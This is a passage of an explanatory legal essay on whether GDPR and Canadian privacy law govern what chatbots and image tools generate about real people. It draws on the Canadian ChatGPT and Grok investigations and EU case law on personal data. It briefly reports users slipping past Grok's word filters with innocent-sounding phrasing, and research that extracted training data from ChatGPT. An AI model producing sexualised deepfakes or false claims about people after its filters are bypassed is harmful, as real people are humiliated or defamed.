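# How far data protection law can govern what generative models output about real people

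## How models come to describe or depict people, and what data protection law is

Data protection law sets rules for what organisations may do with information about people. The German state of Hesse passed the first such law in 1970, when governments and companies had begun to keep files on citizens in computer databases, and well over a hundred countries now have one. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the regulators who enforce these laws have also had to deal with computer programs that generate statements about real people, and pictures of them, on request.

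A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, audio or video (its output) in response to an instruction (a prompt). Developers build it by statistical training on very large collections of text or images. Many outputs about people are accurate and harmless, but others are inaccurate and harmful. For example, ChatGPT produced a story in which Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had murdered his own children. Around the start of 2026, users obtained huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

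Data protection law attaches duties to particular operations on particular information, so it matters how a model produces an output. For example, a hypothetical schoolteacher who has never used a chatbot could be the subject of three outputs. In the first, a user types her name and asks who she is, and the model answers without consulting outside sources. In the second, the user asks the same question, but the chatbot searches the web before answering. In the third, someone uploads a photograph of her to an image tool and asks for changes.

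### An answer from the weights alone

*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, gives an unusually plain official account of how a chatbot produces text. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the investigation began in May 2023. OpenAI has replaced them several times since, but the basic method is the same.

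A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The model consists of billions of numerical weights, which together represent how tokens relate statistically in different contexts. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The software repeats this over an enormous body of text.

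Personal data first enters through the pre-training text. More than 99 per cent of OpenAI's came from automated collection on publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The teacher could easily appear there more than once, for example on her school's staff page, in a local news item and in an angry parent's post. OpenAI said it had collected such material incidentally while looking for varied text. The four offices rejected that description and found that the company had collected significant amounts of personal information, including medical details and information about children, though they accepted that it had not set out to target such information. OpenAI also argued that removing all personal information would be neither feasible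 nor desirable, because a model has to learn how such information fits into a sentence.

OpenAI refused the investigators access to its systems, so their account of the data relies largely on the company's own submissions and interviews with its staff. OpenAI conceded that personal data was present, so the lack of access hardly matters on that question, but the company's descriptions of how well its privacy measures work deserve more caution.

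A second stage, fine-tuning, shapes how the model responds to questions. Human trainers write examples of good answers, and the software adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. Trainers also rank several answers to the same prompt, and a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the probability of answers like those they preferred. OpenAI used this stage partly to train its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive details about people. But fine-tuning also brings in new personal data, because OpenAI takes some of the training material from users' conversations. A colleague who asked ChatGPT for advice about a quarrel with the teacher may have added information about her to that material. The company said it separated these conversations from user accounts and filtered out some kinds of identifying detail.

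The user's question contains the teacher's name, so it is further personal data. To answer it, the software splits the question into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, P(next token | preceding tokens). It selects one, often but not always the most likely, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Software then converts the tokens into readable text.

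No step in this process looks up facts about the teacher. If the training text mentioned her often and consistently, the likely continuation will tend to be true. If it mentioned her rarely or never, the model can still produce a fluent paragraph from patterns in what people write about teachers or about others with similar names. A false statement produced this way is called a hallucination. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners found that OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had made no general assessment of their accuracy about people.

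There is also no obvious place to make a correction. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that its models store no copies of the text they trained on, and that it cannot currently "untrain" a model so that it stops using one person's information. The first claim needs some qualification, because the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has pointed to growing evidence that outsiders can extract training data from models, as Poireault reported in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (2026). A model can evidently reproduce some passages even if nobody can identify the weights that hold them.

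A developer can put software around the model without changing its weights. An output filter, for example, checks a request or a draft answer and can block it. OpenAI keeps a blocklist of this kind. Once it has verified that certain information belongs to the person complaining, it can stop that information from appearing in answers. For models later than GPT-4, OpenAI says it also masks identifying information about private individuals before pre-training, which would keep some of the teacher's details out of the weights.

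### An answer built on a web search

When a chatbot searches the web, the software around the model sends a query to a search engine, retrieves text from some of the results and adds it to the prompt. The model generates tokens as before, but its input now includes, for example, the school's staff page. The software therefore retrieves personal data about the teacher when the user asks the question, from identifiable pages, and that data may be newer than anything in the training text.

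This makes a true answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The page may be wrong or may concern another woman with the same name. The model may also mix up the contents of two pages, or fill a gap between them with a plausible guess from its weights. The user can check the answer if the chatbot displays its sources. When the Canadian investigators tested ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024, GPT-3.5 gave no sources, and GPT-4 gave them only inconsistently when it used its search feature.

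The remedies differ too. Removing the teacher's name from the training text would not stop the chatbot from finding a false claim on a live web page. A blocklist would keep the claim out of the chatbot's answers, and so would a correction by whoever runs the page.

### An edited photograph

With an edited photograph, the most important personal data comes from the user. The teacher's face need not have been in the model's training data, because the user supplies it, perhaps from a holiday picture that a friend posted years ago.

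Many image tools are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to pictures step by step, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it in stages, guided at each stage by the prompt. For an edit, the tool also feeds in the original photograph, so every stage depends on both the photograph and the instruction. Developers train such tools to change what the instruction mentions and keep the rest recognisable. If the instruction is to change someone's clothes or the background, the tool generates new pixels for those areas and reproduces the face closely.

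Preserving a person's face in an edited picture is a technical achievement and a selling point. When xAI replaced its earlier image model with Grok Imagine in July 2025, one of the improvements was that edited pictures stayed closer to the person's real face, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). This helps users who want a better background for a passport photograph, but it also helps users who want a sexualised deepfake, which is a generated or altered image that shows a real person in a sexual way. The model invents the body in such a picture from patterns in its training images, but the face is the real person's, and people who know them will recognise it.

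Cleaning the training data would not protect her here either, so the safeguards have to work on the request or the finished image. xAI told the Canadian office that it had both kinds, including classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) that check for words such as "child", and lists of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. A word filter fails when users find innocent-sounding words for the same request, as Grok's users did. A fingerprint list can match only images that someone has already catalogued, so it misses newly generated ones.

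### What the law requires

Data protection law is meant to give people some control over what others do with information about them. Its most influential version is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, and the UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU. The law depends largely on a few definitions. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, who is called the data subject. Processing is any operation on that data, from collecting and storing it to altering or disclosing it. The controller is whoever decides why and how the data is processed, and is accountable for the processing to a data protection authority, an independent public body. The teacher is a data subject even if she has never opened an account with the company, which is much of the law's appeal in cases like hers.

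A controller needs a lawful basis for processing. The GDPR lists six, including consent. Companies that train models on web text generally rely on another, "legitimate interests", which permits processing that is necessary for a proper aim unless the data subject's interests and rights outweigh that aim. Stricter conditions apply to especially sensitive data, such as data about health, political opinions and sex life. The principle of purpose limitation bars a controller from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one.

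The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate, given the purpose it is used for. Much of the argument about chatbots is about how to apply this purpose test, since a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose against which to measure its answers.

Controllers also have duties before anyone complains. Article 25 requires them to build data protection into the design and default settings of what they make, and Article 35 requires them to write an impact assessment analysing the privacy risks before they begin any processing likely to put people at high risk. In its statement on Grok, the ICO (2026) counted creating manipulated images of real individuals as high-risk processing that needs appropriate safeguards. Data subjects can ask what data a controller has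 about them, have errors corrected, object to some kinds of processing and, in certain circumstances, demand erasure.

Canada's federal data protection law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), regulates similar matters to the GDPR but is structured differently. It governs how organisations collect, use and disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity. "Personal information" is PIPEDA's term for what the GDPR calls "personal data".

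Canadian data protection law requires consent to the use of personal information, with listed exceptions. An organisation generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if the use falls outside what the person would reasonably expect, or if it leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. One exception covers "publicly available" information, but regulations define that term narrowly, and a web page does not qualify merely because anyone can open it.

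The other requirement, in subsection 5(3), is that a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would find the purpose appropriate. This applies even when the individual has consented. Courts consider how sensitive the information is, whether the organisation has a legitimate need, whether the practice would meet that need, whether a less intrusive method would work as well at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit.

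The difference shows when developers collect web text. In the EU, a developer can admit that it did not ask the teacher before copying her school's staff page into a training set, and argue that its legitimate interests outweigh hers. In Canada, OpenAI had to argue that people like her had given implied consent by leaving information in public view. Three offices considered that argument and rejected it, while the fourth, Quebec's, applied its own statute. All four had already accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose in itself, but they objected to how broadly OpenAI had collected information.

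PIPEDA has rules on accuracy and correction much like the GDPR's, but no equivalent of Articles 25 and 35. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada still addressed similar concerns in its Grok case, where it treated weak safeguards and incomplete impact assessments as reasons the companies' practice was inappropriate.

### Why a database law reaches outputs

The early data protection statutes assumed that a record about a person sat in a known place, where a clerk could find it, correct it or destroy it. That assumption fits the web page in the second example quite well, and also the uploaded photograph, at least until the tool starts to work on it. It does not fit an answer generated from the model's weights, because they hold no record of the teacher in a form a clerk could open.

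Legislators, however, defined the law's scope by the kind of information and the kind of operation, not by technology. On a natural reading, a sentence about a named teacher is information relating to her, and generating it is an operation. The Canadian offices took this approach in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's joint report on ChatGPT. They cited a 2025 Supreme Court decision that courts should read statutes as able to cover new technology where that fits the legislature's purpose. The ICO took a similar approach in Britain, and its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) has chapters on the accuracy of outputs and on engineering individual rights into generative models.

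A broad definition can bring a model under data protection law without making the law's duties possible to perform. The ICO says that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and it has taken the problem to the government, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. This could mean that the practices are unlawful and must change, or that the law fits the technology badly. The ICO has so far not chosen between these conclusions, and says that a solution will need industry, regulators and ministers to work together. The Canadian offices acknowledged that limits on ChatGPT may restrict freedom of expression, including that of its users, and said they had taken this into account.

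Data protection law also had the advantage that its authorities, complaint procedures and penalties already existed when chatbots arrived, while more specific rules took years. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make people in photographs appear undressed, took effect only in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed the new ban or just more vigorous enforcement of the rules it had. Vergnolle's test case falls under a different statute, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's investigation of Grok under that act was still pending when the ban took effect.

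### The main investigations

Authorities sometimes act without a formal investigation. In 2025 the ICO began supervising eleven developers of large general-purpose models, and by October 2026 ten of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had changed their data practices or promised to. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal case. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission asked X, the social media platform on which Grok runs, to stop training models on information about other people that an AI agent called Grok Bot had gathered. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (November 2026), which relied on reporting by POLITICO. The Irish authority's earlier inquiry, which the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in February, concerns what a model outputs rather than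 the data used to train it.

The Irish, British and Canadian cases about outputs are these, in the order in which they opened, each with the date of its latest published status as of early December 2026:

| Authority | System | Question | Opened | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada with Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | Did OpenAI meet its duties on purpose, consent, accuracy and individual rights? | May 2023 | Findings against OpenAI, 6 May 2026 |
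| Canada: Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Grok (X Corp. and xAI) | Was there valid consent, and an appropriate purpose, for sexualised deepfakes? | 15 January 2026 | Complaints well-founded and not resolved, 11 June 2026 |
| UK: ICO | Grok (X and xAI) | Was the processing lawful, fair and transparent, with safeguards in the design? | 3 February 2026 | Still under way, 8 October 2026 |
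| Ireland: Data Protection Commission | Grok on X | Did X comply with GDPR Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35? | 16 February 2026 | Inquiry announced, 17 February 2026 |

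## When an output counts as personal data

All four investigations assume that a sentence a model writes about someone, or a picture it makes of them, is personal data. If these outputs were not personal data, the rules on consent, accuracy and correction would not apply to them. The GDPR's definition has four parts: the output has to be information, it has to relate to a person, that person has to be identifiable, and they have to be alive. PIPEDA's shorter definition, "information about an identifiable individual", raises much the same questions.

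OpenAI conceded to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners that it handles personal information, so the four offices did not have to argue the point. The leading judgments of the EU's highest court concern exam scripts, immigration files, IP addresses and creditors' comments, so we have to apply them to a chatbot by analogy, though most of the analogies are close.

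### Information relating to a person

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the accountancy institute for his script. The institute refused, saying the script was not personal data, and Ireland's data protection authority agreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). It held that "any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's answers were linked to him in all three ways, since they showed what he knew, the institute used them to judge him, and the result affected his career. The court held that the examiner's comments also related to him.

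Any one of the three links is enough. If a chatbot tells a user that the schoolteacher from the earlier examples once resigned after a complaint, the content is about her. If a headteacher asks a chatbot which staff are likely to leave and acts on the answer, the purpose is to assess her, even if the answer is a bare number. The effect link can cover even a statement that names nobody. If a chatbot says that a school's Latin department leaked exam questions, and she is the department's only teacher, the consequences fall on her.

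The Court has also held that an opinion relates to the person who holds it. A chatbot is not a person, so when it calls the teacher mediocre, the teacher is normally the only data subject. If the answer repeats an identifiable parent's complaint, the parent may be a data subject too.

The Court limited what counts as personal data in *YS and Others* (2014). People who had applied for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal memo in which an official assessed whether they qualified. The Court held that the facts about them in the memo were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority applied the law to their situation. The right of access exists so that people can check data about themselves and have mistakes corrected, and the Court did not think it should also serve as a right to see official documents.

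Chatbots produce a lot of text like that memo. Suppose a user describes the teacher's quarrel with her headteacher and asks whether the school could dismiss her. The chatbot's summary of the quarrel relates to her, but its explanation of employment law does not. A sentence such as "her conduct amounts to gross misconduct" is harder to classify. It applies a legal standard to her case, as the Dutch official did, but it is also a judgement on her behaviour, much like an examiner's comment. *Nowak* is probably the safer precedent to follow, because the sentence could do her the kind of harm that a right of correction is meant to prevent.

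A hallucination about the teacher can still be information about her, even though the model looks nothing up and only generates a likely sequence of words that includes her name. The legal test concerns the link between a statement and a person, and how the statement came about matters little. A credit score is also a statistical guess, largely from data about other people, and lawyers have little doubt that it relates to the customer. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2025) lists a further ruling, in case C-579/21, in which the Court extended the definition to information "resulting from" the processing of personal data. An answer generated from a prompt containing the teacher's name fits that description well.

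### Why false information counts

The most direct official ruling on false outputs comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in its Grok case. The Office found that because a deepfake "appears to be about a specific individual", it is that individual's personal information, even if what it shows is inaccurate. This covers a sexualised deepfake even though the model invented the body and, as the Office accepted, the traits shown may not belong to the woman whose face it uses.

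The finding gives little argument for this step, and it is a regulator's reading that no court has yet tested. The structure of the statutes provides a stronger argument. The rules on accuracy and correction in PIPEDA and the GDPR would be pointless if information stopped being personal data when it was wrong. They are meant for errors such as a bank's false record that a customer has defaulted on a loan. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, made this argument in its 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data.

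So an invented crime and a true biography both count as personal data. The invented crime may also breach the duty of accuracy, but that is a separate question.

### Who has to be able to identify the person

A name is often enough to identify someone, but not always. The Working Party observed in the same opinion that a very common surname will not single anyone out in a whole country, though it may do so in a classroom. With a chatbot, much of the identifying context comes from the user. The answer "she left after the inquiry" identifies nobody on its own, but it does identify a teacher if the user's question gave her name and school. It makes sense to judge the answer together with the prompt, since that is how the user reads it.

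It is harder to decide whether information is personal data when only some people can tell whom it is about. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. The government could not tell from a changing IP address who had visited, but the visitor's internet provider could. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that the address was personal data for the website operator if the operator had lawful means of getting the missing information, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. Means do not count if the law forbids them, or if they would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. Canada's Federal Court similarly asks whether there is a serious possibility that the information, alone or combined with other information, could be used to identify an individual.

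The Court of Justice of the European Union returned to the subject in September 2025, in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The dispute began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, and invited their comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The SRB could match the codes to people, but Deloitte could not. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte.

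The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that the SRB's duty to disclose who would receive the data depended on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments. But according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court also held that coded data can stop being personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of finding out whose it is, so the same file can be personal data for one organisation but not for another.

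Most written outputs about named people raise no difficulty under these rulings, because anyone with a search engine can connect the name to the person. Photographs are harder, because when a user uploads a picture of the teacher to an image tool, the company may receive only her face. It might then argue that she is anonymous to the company.

This would have been a weak defence for X. In December 2025 the platform added a button that let users edit pictures other people had posted, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, so X often held the account the picture came from. A small company with no social network would have a better case on the facts, but it would still have to deal with the Court's judgment in *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania* (2023), about vehicle identification numbers. The Court held that data which is not personal for the company holding it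 can indirectly become personal for that company if it makes the data available to others who can identify the person. The Court relied on this again in the SRB case. This matters a great deal for generative models because a company hands their outputs to someone else, and the user who asked for an altered picture of the teacher usually knows who she is.

The requirement that the person be alive is simpler, but it leaves a gap. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video generator Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful clips. The GDPR would have given the estate no claim, although member states may pass their own rules for the dead. Canada is somewhat more protective, since PIPEDA's exception for disclosing old records generally applies only once the person has been dead for 20 years or the record is 100 years old. Information about a dead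 person can also relate to a living one. For example, a false statement that the teacher's late father had a hereditary disease implies that she may have inherited it.

### The model and its outputs

Whether a model's weights contain personal data is a separate question from whether its outputs do, though people often confuse the two. In a 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, so merely storing the model is not processing under the GDPR. Training turns text into fragments and then into numerical relationships between them, and on the authority's view neither holds information about an individual the way a name in a database does. The authority knew that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but thought such attacks could take disproportionate effort, in which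 case they would not count under *Breyer* as a means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone.

Later that year the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, gave a more cautious answer in its Opinion 28/2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked it when a model is anonymous, and the Board declined to give one answer for all models. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that ordinary queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and the developer needs documents and test results to show that the model meets this standard. Models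 built to supply information about people in their training data, or to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings, cannot qualify.

The Board's argument is more convincing. By Hamburg's reasoning about fragments, a compressed customer database would be anonymous because it contains no readable names, and nobody would call it that. A model's status should depend on whether someone can get the information back out. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that they could recover more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT with about 200 dollars' worth of queries. Some passages contained real people's contact details. OpenAI has since changed its models and blocked that particular attack, so the result doesn't settle the status of any current model, but it does make it hard to assume that extraction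 always takes disproportionate effort.

The disagreement does not affect outputs, however. Hamburg's data protection authority stated that a system's outputs must comply with the GDPR, and that people can make access, correction or erasure requests about them. The EDPB concluded that the GDPR would still apply to personal data processed when a model is in use, even if the developer had made the model truly anonymous before releasing it.

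This is easiest to see with a hallucination. Suppose the training data contained no documents about the teacher, and the model invents a criminal record for her from patterns in text about other people. On either authority's view, the weights then contain nothing about her. The invented record still relates to her, because the user asked about her and received it as an answer.

### Six outputs

The table applies the definition to six outputs, and assumes that everyone in them is alive.

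| Output | Does it relate to a real person? | Can someone tell who it is? | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true biography of the teacher | Yes, by its content | Yes, from her name and school | Yes |
| A story in which she commits an invented crime | Yes, by its content, although it is false | Yes, from the same details | Yes |
| A true account of a conviction that belongs to her namesake, in answer to a question about her | Yes: to the namesake by its content, and to the teacher by its effect | Depends on the details in the question and the answer | Yes for the teacher, and often for the namesake |
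| Her holiday photograph, edited to show her undressed | Yes, since it appears to show her | Yes, for anyone who knows her | Yes |
| A synthetic face, made from a general text prompt, that happens to look like her | Not by content or purpose, but possibly by effect | Only if the likeness is close or someone adds her name | Usually not, until someone presents it as her |
| An obvious satire about a politician | Yes, by its content | Yes | Yes, but exemptions for free expression may apply |

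In the namesake case, the same sentence is true of one data subject and false of another. The conviction is real, so the chatbot's answer would have been accurate if the question had been about the other woman. It was wrong because the question was about the teacher. Checking the sentence against court records therefore can't resolve the teacher's complaint, and a company that did only that would wrongly conclude that its output was accurate.

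A chance resemblance alone seems too little to make the synthetic face personal data. Any convincing generated face will look like somebody, so if resemblance were enough, the law would cover them all. But the picture can still relate to the teacher through its purpose, if the prompt describes her in detail, or through its effect, if pupils pass it round with her name on it. The model may also have copied a real face, in which case the output is a photograph of that person whatever the prompt was. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred near-copies of training pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, including photographs of real people.

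If a sexual image depicts no real person, there is no data subject and data protection law does not apply. This includes sexual images of children who don't exist, which many countries ban under criminal law instead.

Satire can be personal data. If a chatbot writes a comic sketch in which the finance minister loses the national budget at bingo, the sketch is information linked to the minister, even though no sensible reader would believe it. Satire may instead be protected by exemptions. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to provide them for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression where these are needed, and PIPEDA exempts organisations that handle personal information only for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes. It is unclear whether a user's artistic purpose also counts as the chatbot company's.

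### The objection that the definition covers everything

Five of these six outputs are personal data and the other may become so, which seems to support a well-known complaint about EU law. In *The law of everything*, Purtova (2018) argued that almost all information would soon meet the definition, because better technology makes more information traceable to individuals, analytics draws conclusions about people from seemingly unrelated data, and almost any measurement in "smart" surroundings may affect someone. For example, a project on a street in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, collected rainfall and temperature readings alongside data about visitors' behaviour, in order to predict and influence that behaviour. Under the purpose and effect tests, even the rainfall data might then relate to the people in the street. Purtova thought the broad definition harmless at the time, and even welcome,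 but expected the GDPR's demanding rules to become impossible to maintain as they applied to more information.

Chatbots constantly mention living people, for example when they list a striker's goals, say who wrote a textbook or shorten an email about a colleague. Each of these answers is personal data. In principle, each needs a lawful basis and comes with duties of accuracy and transparency, but nobody could run a chatbot that assessed every mention separately.

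However, the objection is much weaker for these outputs than for rainfall readings. It depends mainly on the purpose and effect tests, which can connect a person to information that isn't explicitly about them. A false statement that a named teacher committed a crime is directly about her, and a definition narrow enough to exclude it would also exclude most ordinary files.

Meeting the definition also has fewer consequences than the objection suggests. An output that meets it falls under the law, but the duties that follow often depend on what is reasonable or necessary. The Court has also been willing to adjust these duties when a literal reading would be absurd. Search engines inevitably link to pages containing sensitive data, such as criminal records and political opinions, whose use the GDPR severely restricts. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the Court held that these restrictions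 apply to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, and generally only after someone asks it to remove a link. A court could treat chatbots with similar flexibility, although a chatbot composes its own statements rather than linking to someone else's.

Because of this flexibility, authorities and courts decide case by case how much of the law applies in practice, and companies can't easily predict the result. Critics of the GDPR distrust the authorities with that discretion. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that contributors to a law and economics blog had argued that the same authorities that turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" would read any new exemptions just as narrowly. Purtova instead proposed dropping the distinction between personal and other data altogether and scaling the protection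 to the situation.

### The attempt to narrow the definition

The European Commission tried to narrow the definition in November 2025 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Building on the SRB judgment, it proposed that information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. If a third party could identify the person, the information would be personal data only for that third party, according to a passage of the draft preamble that appears in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026).

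This would change very little for a biography of the teacher, because a company that can generate her name and school can also look her up. It could matter for edited photographs. A company whose image tool received the face of a woman it did not know could argue that she was unidentifiable to it, even though the user knew her, and the *Scania* rule would no longer prevent that argument. The company's defence would be stronger the less it knew about the people in its users' pictures. That would be a strange result for "nudification" apps, whose operators have an incentive not to ask who is pictured, although the EU's new ban on such tools would still apply to them.

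The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the proposal in a joint opinion, and the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had removed the new definition from its draft by 20 February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. In written comments that March, Austria welcomed the decision to keep the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing an updated one.

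White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and kept the current definition of personal data. The position adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. An earlier Council note described a new Article 29a, which would move the "means reasonably likely to be used" test from the preamble into the binding text. It would also have the EDPB give an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. None of these changes would remove outputs about recognisable people from the law's scope.

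The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position when the Council announced its decision, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament does. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading Parliament's work on the package, has said the reform should not amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The Commission's version could return in those negotiations, but it would need support from Parliament and the Council, which have so far shown little interest in it.

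## Who is responsible for an output: developer, platform or user

If an output about the teacher is personal data, someone ought to be accountable for it. X Corp., xAI and OpenAI each told the Canadian authorities that they were not accountable for many outputs. Their defence is that the user, who writes the prompt, decides what the model produces, and that a user acting for personal ends is exempt from data protection law. If both claims were right, nobody would be accountable to the teacher.

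### The companies' defence

X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that when someone instructs the @Grok account to generate an image for X, any handling of personal information "is initiated and determined by the user". xAI likewise said that the person who typed the prompt was the one collecting, using or disclosing the information. Both companies added that they did not need consent from the people shown because users made the images for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. OpenAI, which had conceded that it handles personal information, argued more narrowly that Canada's statutes did not apply to outputs that ChatGPT's users created and used for personal or domestic purposes.

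The defence has some intuitive appeal. A man who asks for a picture of the teacher in her underwear has chosen the victim, the photograph and the humiliation, and the company may not know she exists. xAI's terms of use also forbade pornographic depictions of real people. Nobody blames a typewriter company for a poison-pen letter, but that company has no further role once it has sold the machine. A chatbot company runs the model on its own computers for every request and sends back the result, and most of the legal replies to the defence depend on that difference.

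### The household exemption

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR excludes processing by a natural person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who kept a list of friends' birthdays would need a lawful basis for it.

The leading case on the limits of this exemption predates the GDPR. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, made web pages for parishioners on her home computer. They described 18 of her colleagues in mildly humorous terms, gave some of their phone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. She appealed against a fine of 4,000 kronor, and the appeal court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) held that her pages were not a purely personal or domestic activity.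 According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court limited the exemption to private and family life, which does not include publishing data to "an indefinite number of people". The same limit applies to the GDPR's exemption, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*.

A neighbour at home who asks a chatbot about the teacher and keeps the answer to himself is therefore exempt from the GDPR, but he loses the exemption if he posts the answer on an open web page, however personal his motives. The headteacher who asks which staff are likely to leave isn't exempt, even if nobody else sees the answer, because she is asking as part of her job. Sharing an answer in a group chat of thirty parents is harder to classify. The chat's membership is limited but extends well beyond one family, and the GDPR's preamble says only that social networking can be a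 personal activity.

PIPEDA exempts individuals who handle personal information only for personal or domestic purposes. British Columbia and Alberta have similar exemptions. Quebec's statute applies to people carrying on an enterprise, so it does not cover individuals acting privately.

### The Canadian reply

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its three provincial partners gave OpenAI two answers based on the wording of these exemptions. First, the exemptions cover individuals, and OpenAI is an organisation engaged in commercial activity. Second, they require an exclusively personal or domestic purpose, but OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges other businesses for access to its models. OpenAI doesn't take on a user's private purpose by serving that user.

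In the Grok case, the federal office also had to address the claim that the user, rather than the company, was handling the information. It started with the companies' privacy policies. Under its policy, xAI collects prompts, uploaded images and Grok's outputs, whether or not the information in them is about the user. X Corp. collects posts and users' interactions with them. The office accepted that users supply the prompts and photographs, but the companies collect this material and enable its use through a tool they developed and deployed, and which they host and offer to users as part of a business. The office concluded that both companies were accountable for the content generated on their platforms and had to make sure that the people shown had consented.

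Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the decision as a warning that companies cannot avoid accountability by presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries. That is a fair reading, but the office's reasoning would also cover a webmail company, which collects what its users write and hosts a commercial tool for sending it. Few people think such a company should get consent from everyone its customers insult. The difference is surely that the user wrote the insult, whereas Grok generated the body in the picture. The office mentioned that the companies had built the tool but did not say how much this mattered. It also applied its findings equally to X Corp. and xAI, without working out which of them was responsible for which step.

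The "artistic" part of the defence was not addressed separately, but it should have been, because PIPEDA's artistic exemption, unlike the household one, covers organisations. The companies would have struggled to show that their purpose was only artistic, since X Corp. sells advertising and subscriptions, and xAI sells subscriptions and access to its models.

### Who is a controller under the GDPR

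According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors who provide the means for other people's personal or household processing. The neighbour's household exemption therefore does not cover the company whose chatbot he uses, if that company is a controller or processor.

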